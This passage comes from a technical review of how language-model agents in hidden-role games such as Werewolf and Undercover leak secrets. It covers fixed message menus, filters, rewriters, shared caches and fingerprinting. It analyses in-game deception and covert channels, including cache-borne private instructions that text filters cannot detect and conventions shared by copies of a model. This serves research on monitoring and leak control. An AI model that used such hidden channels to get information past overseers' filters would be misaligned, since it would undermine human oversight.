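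Enforcing a rule can also decide the game. In a CK-Arena game between "tiger" and "lion", both undercover players had already given themselves away by mentioning prides. A tiger player then described a solitary hunter with strength and agility. The judges eliminated that player because they found the description too similar to another player's earlier one of a stealthy stalker. The undercover side won, but its win is little evidence of skill at deception or deduction.

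### Banning the secret word

Banning the secret word prevents the most obvious content leak, but it still allows synonyms, translations and associations. *Leveraging Word Guessing Games* describes a stricter version in which players may not use any character of the word. This suits Chinese, where a character usually carries meaning. It would be too restrictive if applied to English letters, because a player with the word "BERT" could not use the letter *e*.

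A character ban can also block the safest clue. The Chinese words for football and basketball end in the same character, which means "ball". The clue "a ball game" would fit both words, but a player with either word could not use that character and would have to find another way to be vague.

Players can also reveal information by avoiding a word. If a filter in The Chameleon blocks only the secret word, and players mention many of the other words on the list, the chameleon may notice which one is missing. Blocking every word on the list for every player prevents this.

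The referee in Wei and colleagues' game asks for a new description when a player breaks a rule. In a game with secret roles, this request should be private, because a public notice that a player had used the secret word would show that the player probably knew it.

### JSON fields

CK-Arena players reply in JSON, a text format that puts each piece of data in a named field. Their analysis of everyone's identity goes in `identity`, their reasoning in `strategy` and their public description in `statement`. If the engine publishes only `statement`, private analysis is less likely to reach other players by accident. However, the format doesn't restrict the wording of the statement, and an agent may still write part of its analysis there. A malformed reply could also expose private analysis if the software publishes everything when a field is missing.

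CK-Arena requires voters to give only a player number, so they cannot reveal the secret while justifying their choice. The vote itself can still be a clue.

An extra message field can reveal information that ordinary conversation would hide. In Li and colleagues' Werewolf software, werewolf agents attach a confidence score to their guesses about other players' identities. The score was always 10 for a teammate and between 3 and 9 for village players. If an engine published these scores and villagers never used 10, anyone who learned the pattern could tell from a score of 10 that both the player who gave it and the player who received it were werewolves.

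### How much a fixed menu can carry

The strictest format lets players choose only from a fixed list of statements, which makes it possible to calculate the most that their messages could reveal. If each message is one of *m* options, *n* messages can form *m*ⁿ different transcripts. The entropy of the transcript, H(*T*), is largest when all of these are equally likely, and then equals log₂(*m*ⁿ), or *n* log₂ *m*. The mutual information, the average amount that the transcript reveals about the secret *S*, cannot be larger than the transcript's own entropy. Therefore

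I(*S*; *T*) = H(*T*) − H(*T* | *S*) ≤ H(*T*) ≤ *n* log₂ *m*

A yes-or-no statement carries at most one bit. Identifying one word among 16 equally likely candidates takes log₂ 16 = 4 bits, so four such statements can be enough. If the words are numbered from 0 to 15, each statement can give one binary digit of the word's number. Players without a code can do the same if each statement happens to rule out half of the remaining words.

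In a four-player game of The Chameleon with yes-or-no clues, the chameleon hears three informed statements before the vote, which allow eight possible transcripts. The chameleon makes one guess for each transcript, so it can guess at most eight of the 16 words correctly and will be right at most half the time. The format therefore guarantees some secrecy, but this limit is much weaker than the one-in-16 chance of a blind guess.

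The guarantee no longer holds when the secret is a player's role. In a seven-player game with two werewolves, the uncertainty about that role is only 0.86 bits, so a single yes-or-no statement could reveal it completely. To hide roles, players on both sides have to choose each option at similar rates, and a short menu can't ensure that.

Free text has far more capacity than any of these secrets require. The table assumes a vocabulary of 10,000 words and 3,000 Chinese characters.

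| Message | Possible messages | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 bit |
| Vote for one of five players | 5 | 2.3 bits |
| One word | 10,000 | 13.3 bits |
| Five words | 10²⁰ | 66 bits |
| 240 Chinese characters | 3,000²⁴⁰ | 2,772 bits |

Most strings of characters make no sense, so the last figure is far too high for real speech. But even if a sensible message allowed only two choices at each character, it could carry 240 bits. The bound is then useless for a four-bit secret, because no message can reveal more than four bits about it.

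The bound covers only the choice of message. If players can stay silent, silence counts as another option, and votes, delays and failed replies also carry information. Agents don't vote at random even when the messages carry zero bits. In a control experiment for *Leveraging Word Guessing Games*, every agent wrote only a row of dots, yet the first of the four speakers received 32% of the votes and the last received 20%. The order of the candidates in the prompt also mattered, with the second of three names receiving only 7% of the votes. An organiser therefore has to randomise both orders, and can use a dots-only run to estimate how agents vote without clues.

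### The AIWolf statement language

Fixed statements were common in computer Werewolf before agents could talk freely. Contests run by the Japanese AIWolf project have a protocol division, in which programs communicate in an artificial language. *RLupus* (2021) describes sentences in this language as combinations of a subject, a target, a role, a species (human or werewolf) and one of 15 verbs. A player can use them to claim a role or report an inspection, for example, but cannot choose a tone, so the format prevents leaks through hedging, punctuation and length.

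A fixed menu of sentences doesn't prevent leaks through the choice of statement. *Playing the Werewolf game with artificial intelligence for language understanding* (2023) cites Kimura and Ito's method for inferring roles as an example of protocol-based work. A werewolf that accuses fewer players, or waits longer to claim a role, can be recognisable even when all players use the same set of sentences. A menu can make such habits easier to count, because two players who mean the same thing use the same sentence.

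This language can also carry more information than it appears to. A five-player game has one werewolf, one seer, two villagers and one "possessed" player, a human on the werewolf side. With five possible subjects, five targets, six roles, two species and 15 verbs, there are up to 4,500 combinations, or about 12 bits per sentence, though many combinations are meaningless. The AIWolf (2023) rules allow each player ten messages a day, not counting those that skip a turn or end the player's talk. Ten sentences could carry up to about 121 bits, while specifying every player's role takes only 5.9 bits because there are 60 possible assignments.

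The organisers of the natural-language division, AIWolfDial, instead prohibit the protocol and any other format that isn't natural language. *Influence of Utterance Impressions on Decision-Making in LLM-to-LLM Discussions* (Watanabe and Kano, 2025) reports that judges in this division assess qualities such as natural and consistent speech, while the protocol division ranks programs by win rate. One criterion rewards agents for expressing distinct character traits, but these traits also make the agents easier to recognise. They need not reveal an agent's role if the organiser assigns characters and roles independently.

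Comparing the two divisions isn't a controlled test of fixed menus, because the programs differ as well as the language. Li and colleagues' software could allow one, because it records each formal statement before turning it into a sentence. Turning the statement into a sentence brings back the stylistic leaks that a fixed menu removes. To measure them, an experimenter could train one guesser on the formal statements and another on the finished sentences from the same games. If the second guesser identified roles more accurately, the sentences would be adding information about the role.

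### Bidding boxes in bridge

Contract bridge, a card game between two partnerships, faced a similar problem long before language models. Before play, partners make bids that tell each other about their cards, and everyone at the table may use that information. But the tone of a spoken bid can also carry unauthorised information. The bidding box, invented in Sweden in 1962, replaced speech with printed cards. It has 35 cards for bids and others for calls such as pass and double, giving 38 different calls. Organisers first used it at a world championship in 1970. Other reasons to adopt it are that it reduces noise and makes the bidding easier to review.

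Players using the cards could still communicate in other ways, such as by hesitating before a bid. Tournament organisers later added screens that hide partners from each other, starting with the 1975 Bermuda Bowl, a world team championship. Two Italian players were still accused of tapping each other's feet under the table. For language-model agents, the equivalent precaution is to deliver messages without timestamps or other details that could vary with the agent's role.

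In bridge, a message can also mean more than its literal text, because partners agree on conventions in which a bid for one suit may describe something else. Copies of the same language model might likewise interpret a fixed statement in the same way without any agreement, because they share the tendencies that led to it. Nobody has tested this in these games, but the possibility is a reason to run the guesser on menu choices as well as free text.

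### The cost to persuasion and bluffing

Many researchers use hidden-information games to study how agents persuade and deceive one another, and a strict message format may remove the behaviour they want to observe. In an experiment by Watanabe and Kano, thirteen GPT-4o agents discussed two meaningless options, "Plan 000" and "Plan 111". Four agents argued for one plan in positive terms, four argued for the other in negative terms, and the remaining five voted. The positive side won 84% of the votes when the question was which plan to choose, and the negative side won 89% when it was which plan not to choose. The plans had no content, so the agents' framing and invented reasons must have influenced the votes. A menu that allowed only "I support Plan 000" would have excluded both the framing and the reasons.

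The loss may be smaller in Werewolf, where a fixed menu can easily include an explicit call to vote against someone. Watanabe and Kano's results with an agent in the 2025 AIWolf contest suggested that such a call had more effect than vague hints of suspicion, especially if several agents made it.

Players can also bluff when they must choose from a fixed set of messages. Bridge players sometimes make a psychic bid, which grossly misrepresents their cards to mislead the opponents, and a werewolf can use a formal sentence to claim to be the seer. Bluffing disappears when the rules require true statements. *Inferring Latent Intentions* (Quan, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) explicitly bans lying in its version of Undercover so that a program can check statements logically. CK-Arena eliminates players whose descriptions don't fit their own word. Its judges eliminated a human player who held "shark",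 correctly guessed that the others had "whale", and described an animal that lives in the sea but breathes with lungs. In He and colleagues' version, describing the majority's word was a successful strategy for undercover players.

Xu and colleagues also had Qwen2.5 72B follow a fixed style of description, so it couldn't choose how specific to be, and compared its win rates with those in ordinary games.

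| Descriptions | Wins as a majority player | Wins as an undercover player |
|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 68.5% | 36.4% |
| Always vague | 51.7% | 35.7% |
| Always specific | 66.4% | 19.6% |
| Random mixture | 61.2% | 26.5% |

Vague descriptions hurt the majority without helping the undercover players. In a CK-Arena game between "surfboard" and "paddleboard", the majority's clues included "It comes in various lengths", which fits both words. The four majority players then voted for four different people, while the two undercover players voted together and eliminated one of the majority. Specific descriptions mainly hurt the undercover players by exposing them. These restrictions came from instructions rather than a menu, but a menu of only broad statements would probably have a similar effect.

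## Separating, checking and rewriting messages before other agents read them

To let agents speak more freely than a fixed menu allows, an organiser can put software between each agent and the shared transcript. A full pipeline has five steps.

1. The agent reasons privately about the game, with its role in view.
2. It drafts a message.
3. A filter looks for forbidden content, such as the secret word or an admission of the role, and passes, edits or rejects the draft.
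4. A second model, which has no access to the private prompt, rewrites the draft.
5. The engine adds the result to the shared transcript.

Suppose Player 2 is a werewolf and the other players suspect its partner, Player 5. Player 2 drafts, "We wolves should stay calm. Player 5 is fine, and Player 4 is honestly far too quiet." The filter can delete "we wolves", and the rewriter can change "honestly far too quiet" to "has said little". But Player 2 has defended Player 5 and accused Player 4, and the other players may remember that if Player 5 turns out to be a werewolf.

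### Reasoning and speaking in separate calls

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game*, built agents for a seven-player game with a doctor in place of the guard. On its turn to speak, an agent returns a single JSON reply with a private `reasoning` field and a `statement` field that goes to everyone. Werewolf agents sometimes gave away their role in the statement. The researchers attribute this to the mismatch between thinking as a werewolf and talking as a non-werewolf. This is plausible given the probabilities described earlier, because the werewolf's reasoning comes immediately before the statement and affects every token in it.

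Xu and colleagues suggest using one model call for the reasoning and another for the statement, but they did not test this. The effect would depend on what the second call receives. If it receives the role and the full reasoning, the model writes the statement from almost the same text as it would in a single call, and the split mainly makes the engine less likely to publish the wrong field by accident. Revac, the Mafia agent described earlier, also uses separate calls for analysis and speech.

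A stricter split would keep the role out of the second call, which would receive only the public transcript and a short plan, such as "accuse Player 4". The plan could still give the role away, but the message could reveal no more about the role than the plan does, because the second call would have no other information about it.

Cicero, an agent that Meta built in 2022 for the negotiation game Diplomacy, is an early example of planning before writing. Xu and colleagues say that a trained policy chose the agent's intent from a fixed set of game actions, and a language model then wrote dialogue to match. They built a similar Werewolf agent that picks one of 13 actions, such as "claim to be a Seer", and has a language model put it into words. When this agent played the villagers against werewolves run by their main system, the villagers won 27% of games, compared with 30% when the main system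 played both sides.

The 13 actions proved too coarse. A werewolf whose teammate is accused might defend the teammate, avoid the subject or join in the accusation, and none of the 13 reliably produces any of these. A short plan also doesn't guarantee secrecy, because a choice among 13 plans can carry up to 3.7 bits of information, while the uncertainty about one player's role in this game is only 0.86 bits.

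### Choosing among several drafts

Xu and colleagues' main agents write three drafts of each statement, reasoning separately for each, and are prompted to use a new strategy for every draft. A small neural network then picks one. In one example, a werewolf claims to be the seer and accuses Player 1 in the first draft, casts suspicion on Players 2 and 3 in the second, and offers only to listen in the third.

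The researchers report that this greatly reduced accidental admissions of the role, but they give no rates with or without it. The network received no specific reward for concealment during training. It earned 100 points for a win, lost 100 for a defeat, and received smaller rewards for events such as successful kills and votes. If it learned to avoid admissions, it could therefore have done so only because they tended to lead to defeat.

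The win rates provide little further support. Against copies of itself, the full agent won 70% of games as the werewolves and 30% as the villagers. A version that wrote only one statement, but still used the network for votes and night actions, won 66% and 28%. The reported uncertainties are three to five percentage points, so either difference could be due to chance.

The results also seem to depend on what chooses among the candidates. When the language model itself chose for every kind of action, it won 61% of games as the werewolves, the same as a version that produced only one candidate. Self-checking did little in *SNEAK* either.

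If the selector has access to the role, its choice of draft can reveal the role, even if the model wrote all the drafts without that access. Revac's choice of tone can also reveal the role.

ReCon, an agent designed for the hidden-role game Avalon, revises its plans by considering how they will look to others. In Xu and colleagues' adaptation of it for Werewolf, it won 61% of games as the werewolves, compared with 54% for an agent that reasoned and acted without this step. The method covers votes and night actions as well as speech, so the improvement may have little to do with wording.

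### Shared caches that carry private context

The methods so far assume that agents receive each other's messages as text. To save time, some systems also share numbers that a model computed while processing the text. When a language model reads a token, each layer computes numbers called keys and values, which the model uses when it processes later tokens. Software can store these numbers in a *cache* to avoid computing them again. But they also depend on everything the model read before that token. If Alice writes "Let's cooperate" after a private instruction to betray Bob, the stored numbers for those two words also reflect the instruction.

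*Accelerating Language Model Workflows with Prompt Choreography* (Bai and Eisner, 2025) describes a system in which all agents share one cache. When one agent receives another's message, its model reuses the numbers computed while the message was being written instead of processing the text again. In three problem-solving workflows, this made each reply start 2.0 to 6.2 times sooner.

To test for leaks, Bai and Eisner had two Llama 3.1 8B agents, Alice and Bob, play the prisoner's dilemma. Each player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both score more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. The agents planned privately, talked for two rounds, and then chose. In some games, Alice's private prompt included an instruction to always cooperate or always defect. The table shows how often Bob cooperated.

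| Alice's private instruction | Bob's model reads the text | Shared cache | Shared cache after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.3% | 63.9% | 76.8% |
| Always cooperate | 87.7% | 78.2% | 83.9% |
| Always defect | 72.8% | 46.7% | 68.3% |

The cache made Bob less cooperative in every row, even when Alice had been told to cooperate, so some of the effect may be a general disturbance. The difference between the last two rows better measures how much her secret instruction affected him. His cooperation rate differed by 15 percentage points between the two instructions when his model read only the text, and by 32 points with the shared cache.

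Bob showed no sign of having worked out Alice's strategy. When asked to predict her choice, he was slightly more likely to predict defection whatever her instructions were, but this increase could be due to chance. Private information can therefore affect an agent's decisions even if the agent can't report it.

Fine-tuning the model to reproduce its ordinary behaviour brought the difference back to 16 points, but Bai and Eisner warn that this offers no strict guarantee. Neither a guesser reading the transcript nor a text filter can detect this leak, because the extra information isn't in the words. The simplest protection is for every agent's model to process the published text afresh. Ordinary prefix caching doesn't cause this leak, because it reuses stored numbers only when all the preceding text is also identical.

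### What a filter catches

In *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a nine-player Werewolf platform that controls both what agents receive and what they publish. Before each decision, software gathers the public events and the private events that the agent's role may see. It passes these to the agent as plain data, so the agent cannot access the engine's list of roles.

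After the agent replies, a parser extracts the intended action. A canonicalisation layer, which converts replies to a standard form, then removes or rejects non-standard actions, role leakage, phrases in which the model talks about being an AI, and text that resembles private reasoning. Another component checks that the action is legal. If parsing or the legality check fails, a fallback picks a safe legal action where it can.

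Gao and colleagues report that no role leakage passed through the layer in 200 games with one DeepSeek model, during which the agents made 11,724 decisions. That total includes votes and night actions, which contain no speech. The researchers don't explain how the layer recognises role leakage, and they didn't have a separate guesser try to infer roles from the published speeches. The zero may therefore cover only the leaks that the layer was built to recognise. The one interception they mention was a passage of private reasoning, so there may have been few explicit leaks to catch.

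The layer is described as catching explicit statements and recognisable types of text. Nothing in the description suggests it would catch a stylistic leak, such as a werewolf using "too" more often. The study is good evidence that a platform can run many games without obvious disclosures, but it doesn't show that the agents' roles were hidden.

Role leakage is also hard to define in Werewolf, because players announce roles on purpose. "I am the seer" could be an honest claim, a bluff or a slip. If a filter has access to the speaker's role and blocks only true statements about it, every role claim that gets through is false, so anyone who learns the rule can identify the bluffers. Blocking every claim would stop the real seer from sharing what it has learned. A safer filter doesn't use the speaker's role and blocks only statements that hardly any player would make deliberately, such as "as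 a werewolf, I want Player 4 gone".

Some content leaks become visible only when several messages are read together. Xu and colleagues describe a werewolf that claims to be the doctor on the first day and might say on the second that it has no information from the night. Each statement is harmless alone, so a filter would have to compare each new draft with the speaker's earlier public claims. It should do this for every player, because checking only werewolves would make them unusually consistent.

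The organiser also has to decide what happens to a rejected draft. Publishing nothing lowers the chance of winning. When Xu and colleagues made their agents return empty statements throughout the game, the win rate, apparently for the village side, fell from 30% to 6%. An occasional missing message should matter much less.

Fallbacks can also favour one side. Gao and colleagues point out that a witch whose action fails might skip its turn, while if one werewolf fails to choose a victim, the other werewolves can make up for it. On their platform, 28 decisions (0.24%) needed a fallback. For speeches, the engine can privately request another draft, with the same limit on attempts for every role.

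### What a rewriter can and cannot remove

A filter has to recognise a leak to stop it. A rewriter has the advantage that it can remove one without recognising it, because it replaces the agent's wording whether or not anything in it looks suspicious. Let *S* be the secret, *D* the draft and *M* the rewritten message, and hold the transcript so far fixed. If the rewriter sees only the draft and that transcript, then

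I(*S*; *M*) ≤ I(*S*; *D*)

The rewriter's only source of information about the secret is the draft, so an ideal reader can't learn more about the secret from the rewritten message than from the draft. This follows from the *data processing inequality*.

In the earlier example with "odd", "strange" and "suspicious", where two of the six other players are werewolves, one word carries about 0.038 bits about the speaker's role. If the rewriter changes every "strange" to "suspicious", this falls to 0.027 bits. The chance that someone who says "suspicious" is a werewolf falls from 50% to 41%, but players who wrote "strange", which used to be neutral, now also come under some suspicion. If the rewriter uses "suspicious" for all three, the word carries no information about the role.

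The inequality doesn't guarantee that rewriting makes a message harder for a real opponent to interpret. Given the clue "Think of monks, cellars and Champagne", a helpful rewriter might publish "Think of what grapes are used for". An ideal reader learns nothing new from the rewrite, but a weak chameleon that missed the original hint can now work out the word. The engine should therefore run its filter on both the draft and the rewritten message.

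The guarantee also depends on a neutral rewriter. A rewriter can add new signs of the role if its prompt includes the role or if it handles only the werewolves' messages. Even a neutral rewriter affects later messages, because agents respond to what it publishes. The inequality compares a rewritten message only with its draft, so it can't show that a game with a rewriter leaks less overall than a game without one.

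A faithful rewriter also has to preserve a message's meaning, along with any information in that meaning. Every accurate paraphrase will include Player 2's defence of Player 5, and removing it would change the agent's move in the game.

### Fingerprints after rewriting

Sun and colleagues measured how well a model can still be identified from its responses after they are rewritten. They had another language model, such as GPT-4o mini, paraphrase, translate or summarise the responses, then trained classifiers on the rewritten text to identify the original model. Training on the rewritten text makes this a fair test of how much identifying information remained.

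| Version of the response | Five chat models (chance 20%) | Four open-weight models (chance 25%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.8% | 96.3% |
| Paraphrased | 91.4% | 92.2% |
| Translated into Chinese | 91.8% | 92.7% |
| Summarised in one paragraph | 58.1% | 57.5% |

Paraphrasing the chat models' responses preserved 92% of the classifier's advantage over chance, and summarising them preserved about half. Sun and colleagues conclude that a response's meaning does more to identify the model than its exact words do. The models' responses differ in what they include. A language model prompted to compare them described ChatGPT's answers as detailed and rich in background, and Claude's as shorter and more direct.

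A paraphrase can keep much of the original vocabulary, so on its own it is weak evidence for this conclusion. The Chinese translations are better evidence because they replaced nearly all the words. But a translation can preserve the original's length, order and layout, and these may also have helped the classifier.

Dietrich argues that fully hiding a model's identity requires paraphrasing its output, but the figures above suggest that a simple paraphrase isn't enough. In a game with several models, a rewriter may therefore make players sound more alike without making them hard to tell apart.

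Rewriting may remove signs of an agent's role more easily than signs of which model it runs on. The most distinctive word in Cui and colleagues' Werewolf games was "too", which a rewriter could easily drop. A paraphrase would probably preserve over-explaining, but a summary might remove it. These are inferences, because Sun and colleagues used long answers to general prompts, and a short accusation leaves much less to summarise.

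Research on hiding human authorship also gives mixed results, as the earlier examples of bloggers and journalists showed. Wang considers basic tricks, such as translating a text into another language and back, only partly effective. In his example of a text translated into German and back, the classifier was trained only on untranslated writing, so a reader who had seen other translated texts might have done better.

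### Changed meaning and a shared voice

Wang treats the two versions in that example as equivalent in meaning, but they differ slightly. In the translated version, Google holds most of the market "via its competitors" instead of "over its competitors", and "one of a kind product" becomes "an asing product". The translation made the author a little harder to identify, but a reader would also have to guess what the damaged phrase meant.

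Small changes in wording can matter more in Werewolf. If a rewriter changes "I checked Player 4" to "I looked closely at Player 4", it removes the seer's claim to have used their power. Changing "Player 4 may be a werewolf" to "Player 4 is a werewolf" makes the speaker look reckless.

The engine can reduce such errors by using another model to list the claims, accusations and voting advice in the draft and the rewrite, and compare the two lists. The lists should also record how certain the speaker is. If they differ, the rewriter tries again. The comparing model shouldn't see the speaker's role, because it might then judge werewolves' messages more strictly.

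A rewriter also has its own style, so if it handles every message, all the players start to sound like it, which makes them harder to identify. But if a player runs on the same model as the rewriter, its drafts may need few changes, and its published messages could then read more smoothly than the others. Using a rewriter model that no player runs on reduces this risk.

Rewriting messages in a shared voice makes some experiments harder to interpret. If a rewritten accusation wins a vote, the rewriter's wording may have helped, so the result is weaker evidence that the player was persuasive. The same problem affects comparisons of tone, politeness or deception style. It matters less in a study of deduction, provided the rewriter preserves the claims and accusations accurately.

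Agents also need to see the published version of their own earlier messages. If an agent remembers writing "Player 4 may be a werewolf" but everyone else has read "Player 4 is a werewolf", it may deny the stronger claim and appear to be lying. The engine should still store the drafts where agents can't read them, because the organiser needs both versions to measure how much information the rewriter removed.
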